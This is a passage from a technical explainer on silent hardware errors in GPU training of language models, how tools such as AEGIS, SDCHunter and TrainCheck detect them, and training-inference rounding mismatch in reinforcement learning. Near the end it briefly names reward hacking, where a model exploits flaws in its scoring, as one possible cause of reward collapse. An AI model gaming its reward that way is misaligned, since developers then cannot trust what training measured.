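Only 25 percent of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service. Another 25 percent appeared in the first two months, 10 percent within six months and 40 percent around a year after deployment. These percentages describe few chips, but they fit the manufacturer's explanation that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more over time.

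The defects also affected some operations and number formats but not others. The first known error occurred in an ordinary matrix multiplication on only four of the 23 GPUs. On others, it occurred in attention, normalization or the code that moves data around. The researchers tested matrix multiplication on four GPUs in several formats, and all four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16. Their errors were in FP32 and the 64-bit format FP64, and two of the GPUs also had errors in two other formats. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and more complex.

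Altenbernd and Wiesner's injection experiments corrupted only 16-bit matrix multiplications, which these four GPUs computed correctly. A defect in FP32 arithmetic could instead affect the updates to the master weights. However, the faulty matrix unit that Lei and colleagues traced did fail on BF16 inputs, so defective chips do not all fail in the same way.

One GPU gave wrong FP32 results only when the inputs were in certain ranges, and its errors were smaller than 0.001. Another GPU got every FP64 multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as normal. When the researchers repeated the workloads that had exposed the defects, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. The defective GPUs had the same temperatures, clock speeds and hardware error counts as healthy ones.

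A silent error can also cause a crash later. Zheng and colleagues describe an incident with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks. The program assigns the tokens and sets aside memory for each group. A GPU made an error in this bookkeeping, and the program crashed several operations later because the sizes didn't match. The code at the point of the crash was correct, but the error message made it look like a software bug. Engineers have spent days or weeks on such cases before suspecting the hardware.

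### Ten runs from one checkpoint

In another case at ByteDance, the loss spiked during a training run. Engineers restarted the job from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, and the loss spiked again in a similar way. A bad batch of data or a software bug could plausibly have explained both spikes.

The third and fourth of the ten runs that Zheng and colleagues plot then passed without a spike. The fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth spiked again, but at different steps from the earlier ones. A bug or a bad batch would normally cause trouble at the same point each time, as in the K2-Horizon restarts, which failed within a few steps of one another. Here the engineers suspected hardware, stopped the job and took the affected machines out of service to confirm that a GPU was defective.

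The case also shows that a single restart can be misleading. If the engineers had seen the third run's result right after the first, they could have attributed the spike to chance and continued on the defective GPU.

### How often it happens

Google's report on the Gemini models, first published in December 2023, gave one of the first public estimates of how often silent data corruption affects training. Google expected it "to impact training every week or two" for Gemini Ultra, the largest model, according to Data Center Dynamics, which quotes the report. In 2024, Meta's report on Llama 3 attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to such faults, as Ma and colleagues recount, or one every nine days on a cluster of up to 16,000 GPUs. These accounted for only about 1.4 percent of failures, according to Zheng and colleagues.

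These figures may leave out most faults, because a fault is counted only if it disrupts training or fails a check. Lei and colleagues provide a more complete count from ByteDance, whose monitor AEGIS checks selected calculations while a model trains. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss. The training software, including its checks for NaN and Inf, did not detect the other 15.

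Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is one per 1.9 million, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The rate fell as engineers removed the faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. On 10,000 GPUs, that would be a drop from one every six days to one every 15.

The count is a minimum because AEGIS checks some operations only occasionally, to save time, and does not check others at all. Engineers found one more defective GPU by other means, and its errors were in a part of the model that AEGIS did not monitor.

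ByteDance had one visible failure per 12 million GPU-hours. Meta's six interruptions come to about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours if all 16,000 GPUs ran throughout the 54 days. If Meta also had five silent incidents for every visible one, it would have missed about 30. That estimate is only a rough illustration, because the companies used different chips and may have screened them and counted faults differently.

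Even in a ByteDance job on about 10,000 GPUs, a single incident caused pronounced spikes in both the loss and the gradient norm. Engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed the job.

Chance events such as cosmic rays can also flip bits in a healthy chip. The first version of the Gemini report listed cosmic rays as a cause of machine failures, but Google later removed the mention, according to Data Center Dynamics. At ByteDance, every incident that AEGIS detected came from a GPU that made errors again, seconds to days later. In one incident, a memory fault changed a single bit of a stored number between the forward and backward passes, and the memory's error correction did not report it.

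A permanent fault can also seem to go away. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged for faulty memory, and it then passed every test. A month later, it was producing silent errors again.

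## How are corrupted training runs caught, and what do the checks miss?

Detecting corruption by monitoring the metrics a training run already logs takes the least computing time, but it misses most hardware faults. Verifying the arithmetic or repeating it is more reliable but takes extra computing time.

### Alarms on the loss and gradient norm

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that treats a fivefold jump in the loss or gradient norm, or any NaN, as a sign of a fault. The check adds almost no computation, because training software calculates the loss and gradient norm anyway.

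When Zheng and colleagues tried such alarms on GPUs they knew to be defective, the alarms caught 25 percent. With injected faults, an alarm on the loss caught 16 percent, after 127 steps on average, and an alarm on the gradient norm caught 17 percent, after an average of 109 steps. Any checkpoint saved during that delay may already contain the damage.

The alarms also did little to protect the final model in tests by Xia and colleagues. When they corrupted ten numbers at a time in their larger model, the final loss rose by 0.017 with or without an alarm for loss spikes. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, the alarm kept training from collapsing, but the final loss was still 0.115 too high. An alarm for Inf and NaN gave nearly the same results.

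Gradient clipping takes just as little compute, but it only limits the damage from a fault without reporting it, and can even hide it. With a limit of 1, gradients with norms of 50 and one million both have a norm of 1 after clipping, so operators need to record the norm before clipping.

### Checking the size of each update

Gradients vary a lot in healthy training, so Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao look at what the optimizer does with them. Their program measures the typical size of the weight updates in each group of weights and takes the largest, $R_t$. It flags a step if

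$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change in $R$ during the early part of training, $\Delta G_t$ is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With the chosen $\alpha$ of 0.05, the limit is $20\mu$ when the gradient norm rises by 1 and $2\mu$ when it rises by 100. The program also flags any step with an infinite or NaN gradient norm.

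After flagging a step, the program computes it again. In the stress tests described earlier, recomputing flagged steps brought the final loss of all three models back to its fault-free value and added about 1 percent to the running time. But the researchers switched off the injected fault during the second attempt, whereas a defective chip might make the same error again.

Xia and colleagues got weaker results when they tested this method on their own models. With ten corrupted numbers at a time, it removed only about 40 percent of the rise in the final loss, presumably because small errors seldom produce an unusual update. It worked much better against 100,000 corrupted numbers, where the final loss was at most 0.005 too high. The method also slowed training by 11 to 12 percent.

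### Checking a matrix product with sums

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Multiplying a matrix by a column of ones, written **1**, adds up each of its rows. For any matrices $A$ and $B$ of matching sizes,

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The left side multiplies the matrices and then adds up the rows of the product. The right side adds up the rows of $B$ first and multiplies $A$ by the result. Take

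$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 41 and 93. The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Now suppose a defective chip returns 86 instead of 22. The first row of the product adds up to 105, which doesn't match 41, so the error must be in that row. A similar check on the columns would place it in the second column. For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, the product takes $n^3$ multiplications and the row check only $n^2$, so the check adds relatively little computation for large matrices. It misses errors that cancel within a row, as well as wrong inputs that are multiplied correctly.

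The two sides match exactly only in exact arithmetic, so rounding in BF16 causes false alarms. Suppose a row of the product has 4,096 entries, some positive and some negative, with sizes between 32 and 64. BF16 values in this range are 0.25 apart, so rounding typically changes each entry by about 0.07. If these errors are random, they change the sum of the row by about 0.07 × √4,096, or 4.5. An alarm set at 1 would go off constantly on a healthy chip, while an alarm set at 20 would miss a fault that changed the sum by 10.

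### How AEGIS avoids false alarms

AEGIS, the ByteDance monitor that found the 18 incidents described earlier, computes its checksums before this rounding happens. GPUs usually add up the terms of a matrix product in FP32 and round only the finished entries to BF16, so AEGIS can sum the FP32 values, which are spaced 65,536 times more finely than BF16 values. When Lei and colleagues injected errors about as large as the usual FP32 mismatch, the FP32 checksums caught nearly all of them. BF16 checksums did as well only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger.

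AEGIS uses a similar rule for attention. The gradient of the values is $dV = P^\top dO$, where $P$ contains the attention weights and $dO$ is the gradient of the attention output. Each token's weights add up to 1, so

$$\mathbf{1}^\top dV = \mathbf{1}^\top dO$$

Corresponding columns of the two gradients must have the same sum. An earlier error that keeps the attention weights from adding up to 1 will generally break this rule too, so comparing the sums checks much of the attention calculation with little compute.

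When AEGIS finds a mismatch, it saves the few rows or columns needed to repeat the suspicious calculation and puts the task in a queue. The GPU repeats the calculation when it would otherwise be waiting for data from other GPUs. AEGIS reports a fault only if the new result differs from the original in at least one bit, so ordinary rounding does not lead to a report. To keep the queue short, AEGIS raises its alarm limit after a mismatch and lowers it during quiet periods.

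AEGIS makes other comparisons with almost no extra computation. To save memory, training software often discards some results of the forward pass and computes them again in the backward pass. On a healthy GPU with deterministic software, the two versions should match bit for bit. AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each, and this check found 12 of the 18 incidents. It also exposed a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

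In production, AEGIS slowed training by only 0.86 percent, partly because it ran the checksums on just a sample of operations. When it checked every type of matrix multiplication without sampling, the average slowdown was at most 2.35 percent.

Repeating a calculation on the same GPU could, in principle, miss a defect that always gives the same wrong answer. Comparing GPUs with one another can help. AEGIS issues a warning if a GPU's checksum mismatch is far larger than normal among GPUs doing the same work, for example a million times larger. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Another six came from a single GPU over a month, and offline tools never reproduced its errors. At least three of the other four came early in training, when unusual values are common.

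### TrainSDC's three defences

TrainSDC is based on the finding that errors in attention's queries and keys barely change the loss at first but do lasting harm. It computes the queries and keys twice in every layer and compares fingerprints of the results.

To detect other errors in the forward pass, the program measures how much the attention and feedforward blocks in a few layers increase the overall size of the activations, and compares each worker's figure with the median of the other workers. If either check finds a problem, the program discards the step's gradients and recomputes them.

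TrainSDC uses loss scaling for a different purpose, multiplying the loss by $2^{15}$ to make some bit flips in the backward pass less harmful. As in the earlier example, flipping exponent bit 4 of a gradient of $2^{-20}$ from 0 to 1 makes it 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the gradient is $2^{-5}$ and the same bit is 1, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does much less harm. The highest exponent bit is 0 in both cases, so scaling doesn't help if that bit flips.

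With all three defences, both of Xia and colleagues' models finished training with a loss within 0.001 of the fault-free value, even when 100,000 numbers were corrupted at a time. Training took 1.65 percent longer for one model and 6.76 percent longer for the other.

The alarms still missed many individual faults. When a fault in the forward pass corrupted ten numbers, they caught it 43 percent of the time in one model and 41 percent in the other. They caught every direct error in the queries and keys, but often missed errors in the attention scores and weights computed from them. The good final losses suggest that most of the missed faults did little harm in these tests. But the researchers assumed that every fault would disappear on the second attempt, whereas all the incidents AEGIS found came from GPUs with permanent defects. Such a defect may corrupt the second attempt too, although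 most do not cause an error every time.

### Testing chips offline

Operators can also take a GPU out of service and run test calculations on it. These diagnostics take hours per GPU, and two groups at ByteDance seem to disagree about how well they work. Zheng and colleagues say synthetic tests miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues say such tools catch about 70 percent. The table shows where these figures come from.

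| Study | GPUs tested | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | not described | 70% with NVIDIA's diagnostics |
| Lei and colleagues | eight machines that had passed screening and later made errors | 25% with the vendor's diagnostics |
| Zheng and colleagues | confirmed defective GPUs from production | 20% to 37.5% with three offline methods |

The 70 percent figure comes from Wan and colleagues, who mention it in one sentence without saying how they measured it. Lei and colleagues cite it, but their own test caught only two of eight machines. The two measurements with documented methods therefore agree fairly well.

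Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to the strict tests their eight machines had passed before entering service. Suppose a data center receives 100 defective GPUs and its tests catch 70 of them. The 30 that reach training are the ones the tests missed, so running the tests again might catch only a quarter of them. The same tests would then have a recall of 70 percent for all defective GPUs and 25 percent for those in service. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without the missing details about the 70 percent figure. All three figures could also be too high, because a defective GPU that no method found would not be in the sample.

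The tests miss defects partly because many defective GPUs fail only occasionally. Lei and colleagues trained a small GPT model 50 times on a GPU with a known defect, and only one run went wrong. If the chance of an error is 2 percent per run, a tester needs 149 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Longer tests don't help if the defect appears only with inputs that the tests don't use.

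Cloud customers have fewer tools. In *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, a guide from the cloud company Crusoe, Kambli warns that a clean result from NVIDIA's standard diagnostic does not rule out silent corruption. The guide recommends swapping machines one at a time, then running the same job two or three times on the suspect machine and comparing the losses. This can expose a machine that fails often, but if the chance of an error is 2 percent per run, three runs would reveal the defect only about 6 percent of the time.

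### Replaying the run

The most direct test is to repeat the calculation that went wrong, using the same model, data and machines. Testing thousands of machines one by one would take too long, so Wan and colleagues replay the job on groups of machines, then regroup them and replay it again. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The first replay uses six groups of four neighbors, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second replay groups the machines by their remainder after division by 6, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so it is the faulty one. The method works only if the defect shows up in both replays.

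Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance built SDCHunter, which compares healthy and faulty copies of the same calculation bit for bit. Its two-phase process starts when engineers notice something suspicious, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash.

1. The program reloads a recent checkpoint and splits the cluster into two halves, which both train on the same data for fewer than 100 steps. It compares short hashes (fingerprints) of the numbers that pass from one group of layers to the next. If the halves disagree, a third copy on spare machines can show which is wrong. Engineers remove the suspect group of machines, and training resumes within an hour.
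2. The suspect group then repeats the bad step offline next to a healthy group. This time the program compares the results layer by layer, finds the earliest difference and traces it to one GPU. This also takes less than an hour.

Both phases need bitwise determinism, meaning that the same calculation gives the same bits on all healthy machines. Without it, two healthy halves could add numbers in a different order and round differently, and SDCHunter could not distinguish this from a defect. Looking only for large differences would not help, because moving a job to a different number of GPUs can change the loss more than a defective GPU does. ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, how each operation runs and the order in which GPUs combine their results. It does this during normal training too, so that a replay can follow the original run exactly. This changed the time per step by less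 than 0.01 percent, and debugging time fell by 70 percent.

The hashes in the first phase add less than 4 percent to the running time, whereas checking the output of every operation would add 684 percent. Such checking could also hide the defect, since heavy recording made two of the defective GPUs fail less often.

SDCHunter has dealt with 40 incidents at ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues report that it found every confirmed defective GPU in their comparison and 91 percent of injected faults. The first result could overstate how well it works, because a GPU that SDCHunter could not expose might never have been confirmed as defective. SDCHunter also starts only after a visible problem. Fifteen of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found caused no visible failure, so SDCHunter would probably not have looked for them on its own.

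Zheng and colleagues also use deterministic replay to distinguish hardware faults from problems with the data, the model or the software. The same records could help developers test whether a fault during training caused a finished model to behave strangely.

### Checking rules that training should obey

Comparing two runs misses most software bugs, because healthy GPUs running the same faulty code return the same wrong answer. Catching these bugs requires a check against what the code is supposed to do.

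A silent fault in the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model from 2022, went unnoticed for ten days, according to slides for *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The loss curve looked healthy while weights drifted apart across the 384 GPUs, which made the checkpoints invalid. The developers took another four days to diagnose and fix the problem, in a run that lasted about three and a half months.

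BLOOM's developers used the DeepSpeed library. The log for *bf16+pipeline parallelism (#1801)*, a change to DeepSpeed's BF16 training code, lists several fixes to gradient clipping. Faulty clipping could produce the symptom seen in BLOOM. If one GPU clips the gradient of a shared weight and another does not, their copies of that weight receive different updates. Each GPU can keep training with its own copy, so the loss may look normal. But if a checkpoint saves only one of the copies, the restored model differs from the one that was training.

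Checking the rule that all copies of a shared weight must be identical would expose this error at the first bad update. Rules like this are called invariants. Jiang and colleagues developed TrainCheck, a tool that automatically learns invariants from tutorial programs and then checks whether a new training run obeys them.

TrainCheck, which checks training runs against learned rules, detected 18 of the 20 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced from real training software. According to the University of Michigan (2025), where the researchers work, it caught them within a single training iteration, while existing methods caught only two. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries. But it misses any error that breaks none of its rules, which could include a small hardware error.

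*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that tests training software before a long run begins. The system compares each part of the process with a reference that the tested code did not produce. For example, before loading a model, it fills every weight with NaN, so any weight the loading code skips is easy to find. To test saving, it trains the model for one step with a learning rate of zero, then checks that the exported weights match the originals bit for bit.

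Gradients cannot match exactly because of rounding, so Plumbline allows for measured noise. It computes the relative difference

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

between the gradient $g$ from the tested software and the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ from an FP32 reference. It also measures how much the gradient varies between two identical runs and how much it changes between BF16 and FP32. A group of weights fails if $s$ is more than four times the larger of these two figures. If they are 0.5 and 1 percent, the limit is 4 percent.

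In September and October 2026, the gradient check Plumbline found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, 32 of them silent. A fault that appeared in two frameworks counted twice. Plumbline cannot detect a bug in code that the tested software shares with the reference. It also runs before the main training job, so it cannot catch a chip that becomes defective later.

### The checks compared

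The table first lists checks that run during training, roughly in order of increasing overhead. The last four rows list checks that need separate test runs or extra recording.

| Check | Extra cost | Catches | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms on loss and gradient norm | almost none | large errors | small errors, and the cause of a spike |
| Gradient clipping | almost none | nothing, but limits damage | reports no faults |
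| AEGIS | 0.86% in production | errors in the operations it checks | operations it skips or does not cover |
| Update check with recomputation | about 1%, or 11–12% in a later test | unusually large updates | small errors |
| TrainSDC | 1.65–6.76% | errors in queries and keys, and many large errors elsewhere | small errors in attention weights, and defects that repeat |
| Offline diagnostics | hours per GPU | defects that the test inputs trigger | rare or input-dependent defects |
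| SDCHunter | up to an hour's pause, plus under 4% for hashing | defects that recur in a replay | faults that cause no visible problem |
| TrainCheck | recording and checking values during training | software errors that break a learned rule | errors that break no rule |
| Plumbline | short test runs before training | software that disagrees with a reference | chips that fail later |

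## Why does reinforcement learning fail when generation and training round differently?

Reinforcement learning of a language model usually runs two programs, one that generates replies and one that computes updates from them. Both use the same weights, but they round differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same reply. The mismatch can distort the updates until the model's performance collapses, even if every chip works and neither program has a bug.

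### Two programs with the same weights

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to every prompt in a batch. A reward function scores them, for example by checking the answer to a math problem. The training program then makes the tokens in above-average replies more likely and those in below-average replies less likely, and the updated model replies to the next batch.

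Generation is the slow part of reinforcement learning, and took about 80 percent of the total time in one system that Qiu and colleagues cite. Developers therefore generate replies with specialized software such as vLLM and train with a different program. vLLM produces one token at a time, while the training program processes a whole reply at once. The two programs add the same numbers in different orders, so they get slightly different logits.

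Most tokens get nearly the same probability from both programs, but a few do not. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from the model Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the generation program produced "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

### How the gaps multiply

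For each token $y_t$ in a reply, the mismatch is the ratio of the two probabilities, and the ratio for the whole reply is the product over its $T$ tokens:

$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t)}, \qquad \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} k_t$$

Suppose the training program's log-probability for each token is always 0.001 higher than the generation program's. Each token's probability ratio is then about 1.001, but the ratios multiply to $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, over 1,000 tokens and to about 3,000 over 8,000 tokens. Gaps that vary independently around zero partly cancel. If they have a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over 1,000 tokens is typically about 0.32, so the ratio for the whole reply is off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction.

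Most of the harm to training can also come from a single token. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes collapses that often began with a severe mismatch in a few tokens, or even one. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generation program and only 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the reply differed by about 0.001.

### What the update gets wrong

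The training program estimates the update from the average

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y)\right]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward and the gradient is the direction that makes reply $y$ more likely. This is the correct update only if the replies come from $\pi_{\text{train}}$, but they come from $\pi_{\text{gen}}$. A token with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01 appears in the data 40 times as often as it should, so the update gives it 40 times too much weight.

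Importance weighting does not solve a second problem, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) calls the deployment gap. The updates improve the model as the training program computes it, but users get the model as the generation program computes it, and the best parameters for one are not necessarily the best for the other.

The mismatch can also stop the model from learning by triggering a safeguard called clipping. Many training methods compare a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the reply, and stop pushing it further once it has moved about 20 percent in the intended direction. A rounding gap of 0.25 in log-probability looks like a 28 percent rise, because $e^{0.25} = 1.28$. If training was meant to raise that token's probability, the program then skips the token even though the model has not changed.

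Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) calls this phantom clipping. Its experiment rewarded a small Qwen3 model for giving the shortest possible replies, which it should learn within 100 steps. With training in FP32 and generation in BF16, the model barely improved. By step 3, the program was clipping 13.5 percent of tokens, compared with 1 percent when both sides used BF16. Setting the clipping limit too high to have any effect fixed the problem, although the rounding gap remained.

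Pre-training is less vulnerable because its training text does not depend on the model. In reinforcement learning, a bad update changes the replies the model learns from next, so errors can compound.

### Does the mismatch alone cause collapse?

In September 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance reported four failed attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model to reason with tools. Each time, the model learned steadily until its gradients exploded. The team suspected the gap between the generation and training programs only after the standard fixes failed.

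A controlled test in 2026 used VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares VeXact with vLLM on math problems. The 30-billion-parameter model in the table is a mixture-of-experts model, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Model and measure | With vLLM | With VeXact |
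|---|---|---|
| 30B, training reward | fell from 0.574 to 0.255 | reached 0.753 |
| 30B, reward on AIME 2024 | fell from 0.293 to 0.067 | reached 0.534 |
| 1.7B, training reward | fell from about 0.87 to near zero | stayed around 0.93 |

The mismatch was the only difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that it can cause a collapse by itself. The 1.7B result also held with other random seeds.

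The usual warning signs were unreliable. In the 1.7B run, the reward fell to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, but the standard estimate of how far each update had moved the model stayed almost flat, and the gradient spiked only later. In a variant that used the old probabilities recorded by the generation program, the reward also fell to about 0.4, without a comparable spike in the loss.

Another test measured how often updates changed a token's probability in the wrong direction, making it less likely when it came from a good reply or more likely when it came from a bad one. This happened to 17.3 percent of tokens during the first ten steps of a run with vLLM, and to none with VeXact.

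### Correcting the weights

Importance sampling, the standard statistical correction, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by $k_t$, so a token that is 40 times too common counts one fortieth as much. But a token with a probability of 0.001 in generation and 0.1 in training rarely appears, and when it does, it counts 100 times as much, so a few such tokens can dominate a batch.

Developers therefore limit the ratio. Truncation replaces any ratio above a cap, such as 2, with the cap, while masking discards the token or the whole reply. Both make the updates less erratic but bring back some of the original bias.

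Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed cap treats tokens unequally. If $p$ is the token's probability in training and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, then

$$k = p + (1 - p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 2.55 for a token with probability 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. A cap of 2 would cut the first ratio but not the second, although the programs differ by the same amount on both. Yu and colleagues instead lower the cap as the model becomes more confident. In one mixture-of-experts model, this raised the average score on five math tests from 31.0 without any correction to 34.8.

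A correction for rounding can also ruin a run if the limit is badly chosen. In the same model, a fixed cap of 1.13 lowered the average to 8.9, compared with 28.9 before reinforcement learning. In the VeXact experiments, capping individual tokens and also rejecting replies with a large total mismatch gave results close to those of a run without a mismatch. Without such a run for reference, developers have to find the limits largely by trial and error.

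### Using FP16 for both programs

In October 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, running both programs in FP16 instead of BF16. FP16 has steps eight times finer, so differences in the order of addition change the results less. Its narrow range matters less at this stage because pre-training has already settled the size of the weights and activations, and loss scaling keeps small gradients from rounding to zero.

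In a first test without training, on long replies to competition problems, the gap between generation and training in the log-probability of a whole reply was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

The training test used 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A sound training method should raise the model's accuracy on these problems to nearly 100 percent. The test ran in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

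| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | BF16 | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | collapsed |
| Truncation for each token | BF16 | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | collapsed later |
| Masking of whole replies | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Importance sampling without a cap | FP16 | 99% | stable |

The FP16 model scored 39 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 34 percent for the best BF16 method. Before training, the format had made little consistent difference to scores, so the improvement came from better training rather than more accurate generation.

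FP16 also gave better results with a 14-billion-parameter model, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a model derived from Llama. But Qi and colleagues do not recommend it for every model, and they warn that very large ones might overflow. Some smaller models, such as Gemma 3, also overflow in FP16.

### Making the programs agree

In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also change which subnetworks, or experts, process a token. If two experts score 0.300 and 0.301 and only one place is left, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is selected, and the token then passes through different weights. Yu and colleagues found that extreme mismatches were much more common when generation and training selected different experts. Routing replay prevents this by recording which experts the generation program used and making the training program use the same ones, but other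 rounding differences remain.

A more thorough remedy is to make every operation in the two programs match bit for bit. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers checked every operation in the forward pass. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes a system that adds numbers in the same order in both programs, even when they spread the model over different numbers of GPUs. With this system, each training step took 25 percent longer.

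Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps, but the test was probably too short, since the mismatched run in the VeXact experiment with the 30B model got worse only after step 280. Fireworks AI's *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service* reports a mismatched run that failed much sooner. The software was discarding about 45 percent of tokens, and the reward fell from around 0.9 to under 0.2 near step 20, while a bit-identical run remained stable. Fireworks AI sells the matched system, so its example is weaker evidence than the VeXact study.

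The pressure to generate faster makes it harder to keep rounding in generation close to rounding in training. The FP8 system that Qiu and colleagues described in January 2026 sped up generation by as much as 44 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. With token-level truncation, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a BF16 run, but it was noticeably lower without truncation.

Truncation was not enough for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With FP8 generation and BF16 training, the mismatch rose sharply around step 700 and the run effectively crashed. Using FP8 for both kept the mismatch moderate, and the model performed about as well as in BF16. However, when the backward pass used the FP8 variant E4M3, gradients overflowed and training collapsed after about 500 steps. Switching the backward pass to E5M2, a variant with a wider range, prevented this.

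### Is precision the root cause?

Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Precision* (2026). When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems, it collapsed in FP16 much as it had in BF16.

Zhang and colleagues also found that reducing the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch small, although the number format and both programs stayed the same. If the mismatch were only a fixed background of rounding noise, smaller updates should not reduce it. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where the same rounding differences have larger effects.

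Their remedy is to keep halving the learning rate after the replies suddenly become longer. In their runs, the average length roughly tripled around step 100, well before the collapse. They prove an upper limit on the error in the update. This limit grows with the square of the reply's length, so tripling the length raises it ninefold. The schedule stabilized both models they tested, in both FP16 and BF16.

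The results of Yu and colleagues are also evidence against FP16 as a general fix. In three mixture-of-experts models, FP16 raised the average score by less than 0.3 points compared with no correction, which is within the variation between runs. But these runs were a weaker test of whether FP16 prevents collapse, because the models finished training with higher average scores than they started with, even without a correction.

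The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Rounding creates the mismatch, and Zhang and colleagues found that training can then amplify it. The VeXact experiments show that removing the mismatch can be enough to keep a run stable. FP16 reduces the initial mismatch but does not remove it, so it may prevent a collapse in one run and fail in another. Zhang and colleagues did not test bit-identical programs, which would have shown whether their runs could collapse without any mismatch.

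Agreement between the generation and training programs can also matter more than the precision of either one. Hugging Face's model learned when both used BF16, but not when training used FP32 and generation used BF16. Similarly, using FP8 for both was more stable than generating in FP8 and training in BF16.

It is also unclear which correction works best. Token-level truncation only delayed collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but it was the only correction that prevented collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A lower learning rate also helped in the latter, whereas Hugging Face's mismatched model started learning when the rate was ten times higher, presumably because real changes in the model then became larger than the rounding gap.

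### Mistaking a rounding problem for a bad reward

Developers also use reinforcement learning to shape what a model refuses, how honest it is and how it treats users. If the reward falls during this training, they may reasonably suspect the reward function. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* lists other possible causes of a collapse, including badly specified rewards and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring. A team that misses a rounding problem could rewrite its refusal rules and leave the problem in place.

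Ordinary software bugs make the cause of a failure harder to identify. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes training a 744-billion-parameter model to play Super Mario Bros. The software silently loaded the same block of experts on every group of GPUs. Reward also collapsed, which was the hardest problem to diagnose.

A mismatch that never causes a collapse might still affect safety training. In Hugging Face's experiment, which trained a model to write short replies, the rounding gap was about 50 times larger for very unlikely tokens than for common ones. The model could learn to end its replies, which takes a common token, but had trouble learning to suppress the alternatives. Safety training often tries to suppress replies that are already rare, so it might be especially vulnerable, though this is only an inference from that experiment.

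None of the experiments described here measured refusals, honesty or other safety behavior. Most rewarded correct answers to math problems, which a program can check. Rewards for refusals often depend on another model's judgment, so a fall in reward is harder to interpret. Repeating the failed part of a run with generation and training programs that produce bit-identical results would help show whether the mismatch caused the fall. If the reward still collapsed, the mismatch could not be the cause, and the developers would have better grounds for changing the reward.

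## What happens when a serving system computes the wrong numbers?

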